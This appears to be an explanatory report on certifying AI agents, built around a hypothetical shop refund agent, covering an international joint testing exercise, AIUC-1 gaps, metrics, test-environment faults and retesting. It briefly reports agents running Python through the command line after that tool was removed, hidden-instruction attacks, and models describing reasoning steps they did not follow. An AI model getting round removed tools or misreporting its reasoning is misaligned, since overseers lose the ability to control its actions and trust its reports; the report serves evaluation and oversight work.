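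People also disagreed, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The Canadian team gives the larger agent's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while the French team gives it as 60% for the same results. The French team may have left out runs that nobody could score, which would explain the difference, since 89 passes are 57.1% of 156 tasks but 60.1% of 148. If the pass mark had been 59%, the agent would have passed by the French figure and failed by the Canadian one.

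In the second part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other models on 40 hard hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode, with ten attempts at each. They first ran the same baseline to make sure their set-ups were consistent, then each varied different settings.

Changing the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools had no significant effect on success. But one model's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as its temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Two laboratories using different default temperatures could therefore measure quite different success rates for the same model.

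The exercise wasn't designed to measure how closely laboratories agree. Singapore ran the main tests in the first part, and the institutes divided the work in the second. In a proper comparison, several laboratories would each build a test of the same agent from the same written method, run it without seeing the others' results, and then compare scores. The exercise did find several things that would make those scores differ.

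### What exists for the refund agent and what is missing

The table applies the certifiers' requirements to the shop's agent.

| Requirement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed object | Lists of the parts to record | A rule for when a changed agent counts as a new one |
| Operating conditions | Terms for describing permissions and limits | A way to carry a result from one shop to another |
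| Agreed metrics | Success, conduct and attack rates | Shared definitions, including how to count unclear runs |
| A shared test environment | Public benchmarks and government test sets | A common, checked copy of a shop and its payment system |
| Agreement between laboratories | One joint exercise | Separate tests of the same agent |
| A decision rule | Established statistics | A public rule in AIUC-1 |
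| Access and independence | Auditors who see code and logs | Outside supervision of AIUC as a certifier |
| Validity after updates | Retests and lists of triggers | Evidence on which change needs which test |
| Incident data | Proposed categories | Counts of incidents alongside counts of requests |

#### The object and its operating conditions

A certifier needs to know what counts as part of the agent. Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", which lets the supplier decide which agent to certify and with which tools. AIUC has since proposed definitions to the Financial Stability Board, and recommends recording the model version, instructions, data sources, memory, tools, permissions, spending limits and points at which a person must approve an action. AIUC calls the approved tasks, users, tools and limits the "operating envelope", which is similar to what testers call operating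 conditions.

A list of tools can still misdescribe what an agent can do. When the institutes took away the tool for running Python programs, the agents often ran Python through the command line instead. A certifier who states on the shop's certificate that the agent has no tool for exporting customer data should check whether the agent could send the data out in an email.

A more basic difficulty is that each shop's agent differs slightly from the sample that was tested, whereas every kettle is a copy of it. A supplier may sell one agent to a thousand shops, and each shop adds its own refund policy, spending limit and order system. AIUC accepts that a supplier's certificate doesn't by itself show that a particular use of the agent is properly configured and controlled. The shop would still have to test its own set-up.

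A certifier could close part of the gap by certifying a range of configurations. It might test the agent with refund limits of $50, $100 and $500 and with ten different policies, then certify any combination within that range. But nobody has shown how well results from a few combinations predict results for the rest.

#### Metrics, test environments and decision rules

Two laboratories can measure the same thing only if they agree on what counts as success. The joint exercise counted refusing a malicious task as a pass and refusing an innocent one as a failure. But a model could also pass because it was incompetent. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team thinks this was because they were less able to carry out the instructions in Farsi, not because they were more careful. A certificate based on that result could become wrong as soon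 as the model's Farsi improved.

For agents that handle refunds, a trade association could define a wrong refund, a wrongful refusal and a disclosure, and specify how to count a run that crashes. This is one of the easier gaps to close.

Test environments also need checking. In the hacking tests, the institutes searched the records of failed runs for signs of trouble with the environment, such as a missing file or a service that didn't respond. They found such signs in 40% of one model's failed runs and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one task gave the name of a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In other runs with signs of trouble, a more capable agent could have solved the task another way, so the faults don't explain every failure.

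Suppose the refund agent fails 20 of 1,000 test runs, and a fault in the copied order system caused eight of those failures. Without the faulty runs, its failure rate is 1.2% instead of 2%. A certifier could therefore reject the agent because of a fault in the test. To find such faults, someone should first solve every test case by hand in the same environment.

Guidance for outside testers doesn't yet cover most of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is meant for them but leaves out agent tests, red teaming and the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to other sources, including NIST and METR. NIST described the network's consensus in February as preliminary even on automated tests of models, which are a simpler subject.

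One of the network's principles that would help a certifier is that testers should always score outputs in the same way, but whether they should give every model the same instructions depends on the test's purpose. A tester measuring the most a model can do may adapt the instructions to that model. A laboratory testing the shop's agent should keep the shop's instructions, because the agent will use them with customers.

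Statistical methods for setting a decision rule already exist. But regular retests produce false alarms, so a certification scheme must also specify whether an agent that fails one quarterly test loses its certificate or only has to take a larger second test.

The uncertainty should also include differences between laboratories. Suppose laboratories' results for the same agent typically differ by half a percentage point because they use different simulated customers and judges. That difference is as large as the shop's 0.5% limit for wrong refunds, so 5,100 tests at one laboratory wouldn't settle whether the agent meets the limit. More tests there would make that laboratory's estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce the difference between laboratories.

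#### Access and independence

An assessor of the refund agent has to see what it did, including the orders it opened and the payments it tried to make. AIUC recommends keeping records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, human approvals and results. It advises against relying on the model's written reasoning, because a model may describe steps it didn't follow. But Seah and colleagues recommend capturing the reasoning, since it can reveal unsafe intentions behind a harmless result. An assessor can use the reasoning to decide where to look, then check the records to establish what happened.

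This kind of access is available if the supplier pays for an audit, but independence is harder to achieve. Singapore's programme accredits testers but doesn't certify agents. AIUC-1 leads to a certificate, but no outside body supervises the company that issues it. A national accreditation body could assess AIUC against ISO/IEC 17065, as such bodies do for other certifiers. One of its first questions would probably be about the help AIUC gives suppliers before testing them.

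#### Updates and incidents

Under AIUC-1, AIUC tests the agent each quarter and an auditor returns each year. If the supplier replaces the model the day after a quarterly test, the shop's agent could handle 30,000 requests before the next test. The scheme reduces this risk by requiring the supplier to test significant changes before releasing them, but those tests aren't independent. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

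AIUC says an organisation should reassess an agent after changes such as new models, instructions or tools, more customers, a new country, a near miss or new threats. The shop could therefore need a new assessment even if neither it nor its supplier had changed anything. AIUC prefers repeating only the affected tests if the organisation can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. With a language model, the shop can check this only by running a sample of the other tests.

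Incident data would show whether a pass mark is related to harm. If agents that score 99.5% cause as many disclosures as agents that score 98%, the score is measuring the wrong thing. AIUC proposes that organisations classify incidents and near misses by cause, type of failure, consequence, how and when they were detected, and which control limited the damage. These categories would let a certifier compare a report from a shop with one from a bank.

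Incident counts aren't enough without the number of requests. Forty disclosures among ten million requests would match the shop's limit of four per million, but forty among one million would be ten times the limit. Insurers will collect some incident data through claims, but they will miss harms that no one claims for, and they have commercial reasons to keep the data they do collect private.

### Whether to certify agents now

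The case for certifying agents early is that certification improves with use. Zeltser, who has followed security certifications for years, expects AIUC-1 to settle over several cycles as auditors compete, suppliers learn and buyers ask better questions. Demand from buyers gives suppliers a reason to pay for tests they would otherwise skip. Each test can expose a bad metric or a broken environment, and insurers can't learn to price agents' failures without insuring against some of them. If certifiers waited for laboratories to agree, perhaps nobody would pay for the work needed to reach agreement.

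However, buyers may treat an early certificate as proof that an agent is safe. The people who approve purchases often have little time, and a certificate lets them meet a requirement quickly. If many suppliers rely on the same few testers, one blind spot can affect them all. AIUC itself warns that concentration among assessors can produce "correlated false confidence". An established scheme is also hard to tighten, because suppliers that already hold certificates would object to losing them.

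Whether a certificate helps a buyer depends on what testing it replaces. Suppose half of all refund agents on the market are bad, and a scheme certifies 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Then 40% of certified agents are bad, which is better than the 50% a shop would face with no testing. But suppose the shop has its own test, which also passes 90% of the good agents but only 5% of the bad ones. About 5% of the agents that pass this test are bad, so the shop would be much worse off if it dropped the test because the supplier had a certificate. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for any agent certificate.

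Narrow certification claims are therefore easier to defend now than broad ones. No one can test a claim as broad as "This agent is safe and reliable", but a certifier could defend a statement that version 4.2 of the agent, with refunds limited to $100 and a named set of tools, made no payment to a stranger in 3,000 attempted attacks in November. The shop could compare the certified version, limits and tools with its own to see which tests it still had to run.
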